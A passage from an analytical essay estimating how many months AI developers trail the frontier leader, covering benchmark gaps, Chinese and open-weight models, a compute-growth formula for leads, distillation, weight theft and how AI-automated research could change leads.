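But on 10 November Musk said the next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that he expected Grok 5 to pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, but gave no independent test results. If he is right, xAI will pass Opus 5.5 about four months after its release. That would no longer put xAI in first place, because Anthropic had released the stronger Fable 5.2 the day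 before he spoke. In *AI #196*, Zvi thinks SpaceX should probably give up and sell its computing power.

Microsoft and Amazon are harder to place. Neither had a model in Artificial Analysis's top six in October. Microsoft announced a new model that month, and Suleyman claimed that it beat GPT-5.6 in a private comparison. If he is right, Microsoft is roughly three months behind OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but outsiders can't check the comparison. The lag of Amazon's own models is best treated as unknown.

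### How long anyone stays first

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for about a year, until February 2024. From then until June 2026, first place changed hands 17 times, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 kept it longest in that period, for just over three months.

Those changes were from one model to another, sometimes within the same company. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, OpenAI's o1 replaced its own o1-mini in December 2024. Google took the record with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI regained it with o3 sixteen days later. When several companies are only weeks apart in ability and each releases a major model every few months, the company with the most recent release will often lead.

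Some changes at the top may also be statistical noise. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 169. Under Epoch's new scoring method, Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 166. So the index can distinguish models a couple of months apart, but not reliably those only a week or two apart.

The ranking can even depend on how long the tester lets a model think. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in late November, Fable 5.2 still led Artificial Analysis's index at its maximum setting, but the leading models tied at 62 at a more ordinary setting, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

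### Chinese and open-weight models

Since 2023, every model at the ECI frontier has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so comparing open models with closed ones largely means comparing China with the United States.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model overall had not been significantly better than that model. This standard is lenient, because Epoch recalculated the scores from many random samples of its benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open-weight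 model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap over the same period was 8 points, which is 6.4 months at 15 points a year, so six months seems the better estimate.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch's October estimate that open-weight models trailed the leaders by six to seven months in cyber abilities, meaning skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a version of the ECI built from cyber tests, between GPT-5.4 (157), from March, and GPT-5.5 (162), from April. But Epoch's estimate measures the lag up to October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so it was about four to five months behind when counting from release to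 release. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the cyber scores come from only a few tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and measured the lag between models' release dates. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier. On 70 short cyber tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

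The lag was longer on simulated attacks with many steps. One simulation has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. AISI has fewer of these simulations than short tasks, so it treats them as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a cyber skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

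AISI's equivalent figure for most of 2025 was six to ten months, so the lag had narrowed, but the capability gap may not have. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 matched only models from before those jumps. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but still called it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

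Lyptus Research, like METR, measures the gap using task length. It found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder. In its data, the length of the tasks that models could complete had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could manage tasks about half as long as closed models could.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, used METR's data and got 4.4 months, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its own technology chief called the study partly advocacy. It also estimated that the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed ones. At those rates open models would draw level in about eleven months:

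(4.4 / 5.5) / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11.

A straight-line estimate of how many months open models need to catch up divides the number of doublings they are behind by the number they gain on the leaders each month. But on scaling01's fit to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Chinese models never catch up. Such estimates depend too heavily on the choice of test to be very useful as forecasts.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

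The choice of test mattered most in the argument over Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three had come out in the previous seven weeks, so Moonshot seemed to have almost caught up.

scaling01 objected to the selection of tests. Of the 35, 24 measured vision or work as an agent, meaning that the model carries out a task over many steps. None measured cyber ability or the handling of very long texts, and there was little serious mathematics. On Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 came third and was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, or 2.9 months when scaling01 compared fitted trends. But the company chooses that index's weights by hand, and 58% of the weight was then on agent tasks and short coding problems.

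Using early results, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90% range from 153.9 to 158.2. That score put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the leaders, or 6.1 months on fitted trends. At 15 points a year, the 90% range covers more than three months of progress. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

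scaling01 extended the ECI trends and projected a longer gap, with Chinese models reaching the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. This required guessing Mythos Preview's ECI, which had no official value, and assuming that the trend would continue. Still, the 11-month figure is more useful than the 1.2-month one for estimating T_F − T_L.

Both sides may have been right about what they measured. Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in coding and further behind in mathematics. An index that covers more skills is the better guide to the distance to superintelligence.

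### Why the real lag may be different

All of these estimates depend on models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Followers hold models back too. Z.ai, for example, delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety work. What biases a comparison of release dates is the difference between the two delays:

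true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

If the measured lag is four months, but the leader waits six weeks to release a finished model and the follower waits two weeks, the true lag is about five months. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing at American companies could add about a month.

Developers also train their models to score highly on well-known tests. Epoch says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, and suggests open-weight developers optimise harder for the public ones. When Artificial Analysis moved to a version of its index that gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers, the gap between the best open-weight and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. The new version also tests different skills, so secrecy can't explain the whole increase, but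 it probably explains some of it.

Copying may have a similar effect. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Anthropic says it has traced several such efforts to Chinese laboratories. A copied model might learn to answer common kinds of questions, including those in benchmarks, without improving as much on unfamiliar work. There is some evidence of this weakness, though it doesn't establish the cause. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on the well-defined tasks, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

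But followers' test results do reflect some real ability. Epoch's researchers also had GLM-5.3 attack six recent versions of Firefox in an offline experiment. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model built working attacks on all six, for about $1,000 each, using published security fixes that had not yet reached users.

The lag also differs by skill. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, while Kimi K3 was roughly level with the leaders in coding. An average hides such differences and may be the wrong number for predicting an arrival date. If a system has to be good at everything to count as superintelligent, a follower that is one month behind in coding and seven months behind in another necessary skill is seven months behind overall.

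## What decides how quickly a follower catches up?

A follower can catch up by getting more computing power or by making better use of what it has. To make better use of it, the follower can invent better methods, copy a rival's, hire people who know them, train on the rival's outputs or steal the finished model. A short formula converts each advantage into months, which makes them easier to compare. The formula applies while people still direct the research, since AI systems that do the research themselves could change the rates.

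### A formula for the lead

Suppose a developer arrives when its effective compute reaches a threshold E. The leader has a computing budget of C_L today and the follower has C_F. Each budget grows by a factor g a year, and better algorithms make each unit of computing power worth a times as much every year. After t years the leader's effective compute is C_L × (g·a)^t, so it arrives at

T_L = ln(E / C_L) / ln(g·a).

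The follower's date has C_F in place of C_L. Subtracting one date from the other makes E cancel:

lead = ln(C_L / C_F) / ln(g·a), in years.

Somebody with no idea how much compute superintelligence requires can therefore still estimate the lead.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithms have become roughly 2 to 6 times as efficient each year. With g = 5, a = 3 and a leader that has four times the follower's compute, the lead is

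ln 4 / ln 15 ≈ 0.51 years, or about 6 months.

Each further doubling of the leader's advantage adds only about 3 months.

This assumes that the follower gets every new idea on the same day as the leader. If ideas take d years to spread, the follower's algorithms are always d years old, and the lead becomes

(ln(C_L / C_F) + d × ln a) / ln(g·a).

A six-month delay adds about 2.4 months to the time the follower takes to catch up, for a total of 8.6 months. It adds less than six months because the follower's budget keeps growing while it waits, and the extra compute partly makes up for its worse algorithms.

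If g falls from 5 to 2, the lead without any delay rises from 6 months to about 9. Slower growth lengthens leads because the follower takes longer to build up the compute the leader had when it arrived. Some slowdown is likely. In June, Mantell and Stewart reported a projection that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion on capital equipment in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, a rise of about a third. The leading AI developers can grow faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but only for a while, because their share can't exceed 100%. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, most AI computing power probably goes to other uses.

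### Buying computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers were using at the end of 2025. The unit is one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The table's last column shows how far each developer would trail OpenAI if compute were the only difference, using the formula with g = 5 and a = 3.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Implied months behind OpenAI |
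|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 0.4 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 1.7 |
| Meta's Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.5 |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4.6 |

Each gap amounts to less than five months. Anthropic topped the rankings for parts of 2026 even though it started the year with about a third less compute than OpenAI, so other differences can easily outweigh gaps of this size.

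These totals also include the chips that serve customers. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Meta could have matched OpenAI's research compute by putting seven-eighths of its own into research, but outsiders don't know how Meta divided it. A follower with few users has a small advantage because it can put a larger share of its chips into research.

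The budgets don't all grow at the same rate, either. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If chips followed spending exactly, Anthropic would close the gap in the table in about 16 months:

ln(1.74 / 1.19) / ln(4/3) ≈ 1.3 years.

Large technology firms are well placed to buy compute. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent what they use. But a parent company's chips don't all go to its AI laboratory. Google rents some to Anthropic, and Meta uses many to choose which advertisements to show, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, both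 of which are ahead of xAI. A large firm can move chips from its older business to its laboratory, but it gives up revenue when it does.

### Getting the same capability for less

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about 3× to 60× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three low estimates, all roughly 3× to 4× a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A much-cited 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues also found about 3× a year, using language models from 2012 to 2023 and covering only pre-training.

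*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and got higher figures. Its main approach found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. A more direct approach looked for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute. It gave a factor of about 10, with individual results from 2 to 400.

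*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimate. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index, Scher listed the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them. He fitted a line to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median fall across the scores was 16-fold per year. The average, using weights he chose himself, was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

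The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measures catch-up efficiency, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. The lower estimates are usually meant to measure how much algorithmic improvements advance the frontier. Catch-up can be faster because later developers can train on the outputs of existing models and already know that the result is possible.

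Scher's higher figure is also fragile. His result for one score was 2-fold a year and for another nearly 30,000-fold. A commenter objected that models such as Grok 3 used a great deal of compute inefficiently, which makes the models that followed look like breakthroughs. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. Although they disagreed about the method, the commenter's forecast of roughly a 13-fold fall over the following year was close to Scher's own expectation of about 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200.

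Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows how extrapolating from a few data points can produce absurd rates of progress. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold improvement in efficiency recurred every month, it would compound to 5^12-fold in a year, or about 244 million. The essay's guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

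Catch-up efficiency is the right rate for calculating the lead. Once the leader arrives, the compute needed falls at the catch-up rate, starting from the amount the leader used, while the follower's budget grows by g. The follower arrives when its budget covers the amount needed. The formula is the same, except that the catch-up rate replaces a. This table again gives the leader four times the follower's compute and sets g at 5.

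| Estimate | Yearly factor | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper | 3 | 6.1 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main approach | 6 | 4.9 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct approach | 10 | 4.3 |
| Scher, median | 16 | 3.8 |
| Scher, weighted average | 57 | 2.9 |

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ by a factor of 19, but this changes the lead by a factor of only about two. The higher estimates already include the benefits of copying, so adding a separate delay for ideas to spread would count the same thing twice. They probably also reflect some training aimed at the benchmarks themselves, which would make catch-up look faster than it is.

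Leads could be longer than any in the table because some innovations save more compute the more compute a developer has. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared an older kind of network with a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer was 6 times as efficient in very small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. They extrapolated to the largest runs of 2025 and concluded that most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency came from innovations of this kind. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so it is weak evidence about the exact size of the effect.

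If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress in algorithms came from building bigger models, and a follower can't benefit from it until it has the compute to build them too. In the extreme case where better algorithms don't help the follower at all without more compute, a falls to 1 and the lead is ln 4 / ln 5 years, or about 10 months.

### Ideas and the people who carry them

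Many of the ideas don't take much compute to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations and estimated the compute used to develop each. It concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow such innovation dramatically. This is compatible with Gundlach's result, because an idea can take little compute to discover and still be useful mainly in large models.

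A follower can also learn an idea from a paper, from gossip between researchers or from the behaviour of a finished product. Sometimes just knowing that a result is possible helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one laboratory makes a breakthrough, the others put much more effort into reproducing it. The essay's best example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew only the outline of its design, but had a rival system within seven months of its release. The copy used perhaps half the compute and scored 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

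Language-model developers have moved faster. OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Several other developers followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic had the method working about two weeks after the announcement. If that is true, a follower with strong researchers may need little more than the news that a method works to reproduce it. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so followers took longer to catch up than the time since the announcement suggests.

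A follower that understood a new method on the day of release would still have to train a model with it. If training takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve.

Hiring is the most direct way to get unpublished knowledge. Researchers who change jobs can't legally take their former employer's code, but they can remember which experiments failed. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so the richest laboratories have an advantage in hiring too. Some researchers leave them for smaller rivals, such as the French company Mistral, but others go the opposite way. Ideas also move in both directions, and the leader can read everything an open-weight developer publishes.

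### Training on a rival's outputs, or stealing the model

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is probably the cheapest way to catch up. DeepSeek transferred much of its R1 model's reasoning ability to smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax could have collected around 100 billion tokens from Claude, if Anthropic's accusations against it are accurate.

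How much compute distillation saves is uncertain. DeepSeek's distilled models suggest that it cuts the compute needed several-fold on a set of hard science questions and more than a hundredfold on a set of mathematics problems. Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold across a broad range of abilities. The distilled model also can't be too small. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter version scored 62% on the science questions, not far below R1's 72%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 34%.

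A threefold saving is worth about 5 months by the formula (ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 0.41 years). That figure is best treated as an upper limit when the threshold is new, because the follower can't copy the leader's answers until it can get them, and the leader might keep its best model for itself or a few selected customers. Distillation also doesn't replace all of the trial-and-error training, so the follower still has to build the practice environments for it.

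A follower that steals the leader's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, doesn't have to train a model itself and needs only enough chips to run the stolen one. Its arrival date is the leader's date plus the time it takes to steal the weights and set up the model, whatever C_L and C_F are. But the follower gets only the version it stole, and improving it takes the same compute and skill as before.

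There is much less public evidence on theft than on the other routes. Money may help a state steal a model, but it helps Meta or Microsoft much less, because a listed American company could hardly use a stolen model in its products without ending up in court.

### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI concludes that better efficiency probably couldn't make up for a gap that large. A more efficient method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, so if both become three times as efficient, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage.

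Copying and distillation mostly bring a laboratory level with the leader, but it could in principle overtake the leader by inventing better methods. Epoch AI expects richer laboratories to innovate faster, because most of a developer's research compute goes to experiments and a richer laboratory can test more ideas. Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute, produced the Transformer and the first reasoning models. A shortage of compute might still push a laboratory towards ideas that richer rivals consider too risky for an enormous training run. DeepSeek, for example, devised a memory-saving form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates one word to another. Epoch AI doesn't rule out that a large breakthrough could put a poorer laboratory ahead.

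The formula gives a similar result. At g = 5 and a = 3, a tenfold gap means a lag of about 10 months. If distillation cut the gap to about threefold, the lag would be 5 months. The average lag of Chinese models, seven months, falls between the two. The agreement is only rough, since Z.ai's gap with Anthropic is larger than tenfold and other Chinese developers have more compute than Z.ai.

The conclusion is much less discouraging for a large technology firm. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had less than three times the compute of either Meta or xAI. The efficiency gain that isn't enough for a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute to catch up could completely close a twofold gap.

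### What money did for Meta

Meta had computing power before it had a good model. At the end of 2025, its laboratory used a little over half as much computing power as OpenAI, which the formula converts into a lag of 2.5 months. Two months later, Meta's measured lag was 19.5 months. Outdated algorithms alone could explain the difference only if they were about three and a half years old, which isn't credible. A better explanation is that Llama 4 failed and Meta then released no strong model for a year. The formula estimates what a developer could do if it used its resources as well as its rivals do, and Meta hadn't used them that well.

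Zuckerberg responded by spending money on people. Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* quotes a Wall Street Journal report from mid-2025 that he had personally contacted hundreds of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs for a new team of about 50. Some of the offers were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The money got Meta a team, but some people still refused because they had doubts about Meta's recent results, its repeated reorganisations and what Zuckerberg meant by superintelligence.

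The new team then spent nine months rebuilding the way Meta trains models, including their design and the selection of data. According to Fortune (2026), Meta claims that the resulting model, Muse Spark, could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. No outsider has confirmed that figure. If it is right, how impressive it is depends on the disputed rate at which algorithms improve. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed 10-fold a year, everybody else improved by about as much in the year between the two models. If the reduction is 3-fold a year, Meta made about two years' progress in one, probably because Llama 4 had so much room for improvement.

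Muse Spark came fourth on Artificial Analysis's index, according to *Life After Llama*, and cut Meta's lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index to two months, close to the 2.5 months that its compute implied. The match is partly luck, because estimates of Meta's compute span a wide range and lags jump with each release, but it fits the view that Meta had mainly lacked people and methods, which took it about a year to acquire. During the nine months of rebuilding, the frontier on the Epoch index rose by about 11 points, its usual pace, which Meta could not have slowed by spending more.

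Compute became more useful once the methods worked. Meta compared Muse Spark 1.3 with the larger Muse Wonder Full. When the two scored the same on tasks Meta had targeted in training, the larger model did better on tasks it hadn't targeted. Meta attributes this to the larger model's stronger base model. These are Meta's own tests, but they suggest that broad ability is hard to get without a lot of compute.

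Having a strong large model also made Meta less dependent on its rivals for training data. According to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026), Meta used Muse Wonder Full to help train Muse Ember, a small model that scored 36 on Artificial Analysis's index, tying with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and beating OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which scored 28. However, competing on small models is easier than competing to build the most capable model.

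Meta's experience suggests that spending can take a large firm from more than a year behind to a few months behind in about a year, but it isn't evidence that spending can close the remaining gap. A follower can buy a rival's unpublished results only by hiring people who know them, and it can copy only what already exists elsewhere.

### Where the formula breaks down

Effective compute might not be enough to reach superintelligence. If it also takes an idea that nobody has had yet, and no realistic amount of compute can replace that idea, both developers may have enough chips long before either finds it. Whoever finds it arrives first, and the lead is the time the idea takes to reach the follower plus the time the follower needs to train a model with it. A six-month delay in learning the idea then adds six months to the lead instead of 2.4. An extra $100 billion of chips would hardly help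 the follower, but hiring someone who knows the idea might eliminate most of that delay.

The formula also assumes that the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's. American export controls prevent Chinese developers from buying the best chips freely, and China's own chips are not yet a full replacement. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world. Chinese developers can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, but probably not in the quantities they would otherwise buy. Even companies that can buy freely have to wait for chips and for enough electricity to run them.

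A follower can take much longer to catch up if its compute grows more slowly than the leader's. Suppose the leader has four times the follower's compute and is two years from the threshold. The leader's compute grows fivefold a year, the follower's doubles, and algorithms improve threefold a year for both. The lead is then about 22 months, compared with 6 if the follower's compute also grew fivefold. If the leader is instead four years from the threshold, the lead is about 34 months. With unequal growth, forecasting the lead therefore requires forecasting when the leader will reach the threshold.

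Staff departures can shrink or widen a leader's lead. When a group of researchers moves from the leader to a follower, the lead shrinks because the follower learns what they know and the leader has fewer people to find the next idea. Meta's offers could shrink OpenAI's lead in this way even if the recruits never produced a great model at Meta. But the recruits can leave again, and a follower that attracted them mostly with money has to expect another company to outbid it.

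## Would a lead grow once AI does the research?

AI systems already help build their successors by writing code, running experiments and suggesting ideas. If this help brings a better system sooner, and the better system helps even more, progress speeds up. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by this loop. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the original argument in 1965, which was that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine than they could.

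AI could speed up research gradually. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, which explains an early model by the researcher Tom Davidson, describes early systems that speed up AI research a little, intermediate ones that speed it up more, and near-human ones that do the vast majority of the work. Progress also doesn't have to keep accelerating as AI helps build better AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists computing power, energy, data, the pace of experiments and human decisions among the possible limits on this feedback loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that even fully automating AI research might not produce explosive progress, because new ideas may keep getting harder to find. A company could then get a one-time jump in speed, followed by a slowdown.

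Even a one-time jump could greatly change how far ahead three months puts a developer.

### The gap can grow while the lead stays the same

Suppose a developer's research runs ten times faster once its own AI reaches a certain level. The leader reaches that level on day 0 and the follower three months later. The table shows each developer's capability in months of ordinary progress past that level. Both developers hit the same ceiling at 60 months.

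| Month | Leader | Follower | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | −1 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 9 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

At month 3 the leader is 30 months of ordinary progress ahead, ten times as much as on day 0. But the follower still reaches every level, including the ceiling, three months after the leader, so the lead in time doesn't grow. The capability gap disappears once the follower reaches the ceiling.

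*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* says that a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind if progress is steady, but that after a sharp upward bend in progress, the first laboratory could be "many effective years ahead". Effective years are years of ordinary progress, so the phrase describes the gap in capability, not calendar time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also says that AI-run research would widen the capability gap with a rival a few months behind and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

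The lead does change if the two developers get different speed-ups. Let the leader's research run at m_L times the ordinary speed once it passes the starting level, and the follower's at m_F times. The lead at a level x months of ordinary progress further on is

lead = 3 + x/m_F − x/m_L.

If both developers get a tenfold speed-up, the last two terms cancel. If the follower gets only a fivefold speed-up, perhaps because it has fewer chips, it reaches the ceiling nine months after the leader. If it gets a twentyfold speed-up, it reaches the ceiling at the same time as the leader.

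Leads get shorter if AI speeds up everyone's research at the same time. Suppose the leader sells its system to everybody on day 0, and the follower's research also speeds up tenfold that day. The follower is still three months of ordinary progress behind, but at the new speed it covers that distance in nine days.

### What would lengthen or shorten the lead

Secrecy is the most obvious way for a leader to lengthen its lead. The leader could keep its best research system for itself and stop publishing what the system discovers. Secrecy becomes more valuable as research speeds up. If a new method takes six months to leak, and the leader's research runs at ten times the ordinary pace, the leader will have made five years of ordinary progress by the time the follower learns the method.

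But a leader may depend on its rivals' research more than it realises. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models developers that improve one another's research as well as their own. It uses a reproduction number, like the one for the spread of a disease, to compare how much an improvement helps later research with how fast research gets harder. Small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1.

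Suppose each unit of improvement at one of two developers leads to 0.6 units at the same developer in the next cycle and 0.5 at the other. Each unit then produces 1.1 units in all, so the two developers can sustain the loop together, but neither can alone because 0.6 is less than 1. If the leader stops sharing, the follower can no longer build on the leader's work. The joint loop then breaks, even if the leader can still read everything the follower publishes, and each developer is back to 0.6. Nobody has measured these numbers for real companies, but the model shows that secrecy could end an explosion that depended on shared ideas. Secrecy is therefore a dependable way to stay ahead only if the leader's own loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

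A leader could also use its AI's earnings to buy chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate loop, in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for computing power, and computing power produces better AI. They say such effects are already visible at individual companies. This loop is slower than the software one because making chips and building data centres takes time. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The revenue loop also gives a leader less of an advantage over a large technology firm, which has other profits to spend, than over a start-up.

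The leader might also hinder its rivals by refusing to sell them its best system, reserving chips before they can, or hiring away the people they need. It could even use its AI to break into their computers. Each of these would reduce m_F or delay the follower's speed-up, adding months to the lead.

Theft can shrink the lead, and it helps a follower more once AI does the research, because the stolen model can then do research for the follower. If the follower in the example steals the leader's system at month 3, it jumps from 0 to 30 and can start improving the system at once. If it also has as many chips as the leader to run the system on, it catches up completely. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China steals the model weights of the leading American company, and the Chinese project then stays only a few months behind.

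Ideas would also continue to spread between developers as they do now, but they might not spread fast enough to keep up with the research. People need time to learn about an idea and put it to use, and an AI that works ten times faster doesn't necessarily make them pass ideas along informally ten times faster.

The need to run experiments could hold the leader back even if nothing leaks. AI researchers can propose ideas quickly, but testing them takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the supply of chips limits the pace of research, cleverer AI researchers add less to the leader's speed, and a follower with as many chips can nearly keep up even if its AI researchers are worse. Google and Meta would benefit from this more than a small laboratory would.

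AI might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose AI can improve a process that accounts for half the cost of training a model, but can't improve the rest. Even if the leader makes that process free, the total cost falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of rapid but limited progress a "growth spurt". The leader would pull away quickly and then stall, and the follower would catch up when it had its own spurt.

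### How short can one round of improvement get?

Ord argues that any analysis of an intelligence explosion has to include its generation time, the time one trip around the loop takes. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that training a new top model takes about three months. At that pace, a follower three months behind is about one generation behind. If the generation time fell to a week, the same follower would be 13 generations behind, although it would still arrive three months later.

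Ord doubts that generation times can fall towards zero. Some improvements, such as rewriting the software around a model, are very quick, but they probably run out soon unless the model itself improves. Better pre-training takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. If generation times have a floor, and each generation improves capability by a fixed proportion, Ord expects growth in an explosion to speed up at first as AI replaces slow human work, then settle at a much faster but steady rate, and finally level off at a ceiling.

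If the leader is three months ahead, the ratio of its capability to the follower's would rise in the first phase, stay constant in the second and fall back in the third. The leader's advantage is therefore temporary if both have the same ceiling.

An intelligence explosion might stall. Ord lists several possible ceilings, from the limits of intelligence itself to limits of the hardware, the training data or the system that started the explosion. If the leader's design stalls early, a follower with a better design could overtake it. If the follower's design stalls below superintelligence, the lead lasts until the follower finds another approach. A three-month difference at the start of an explosion is little help in predicting either outcome.

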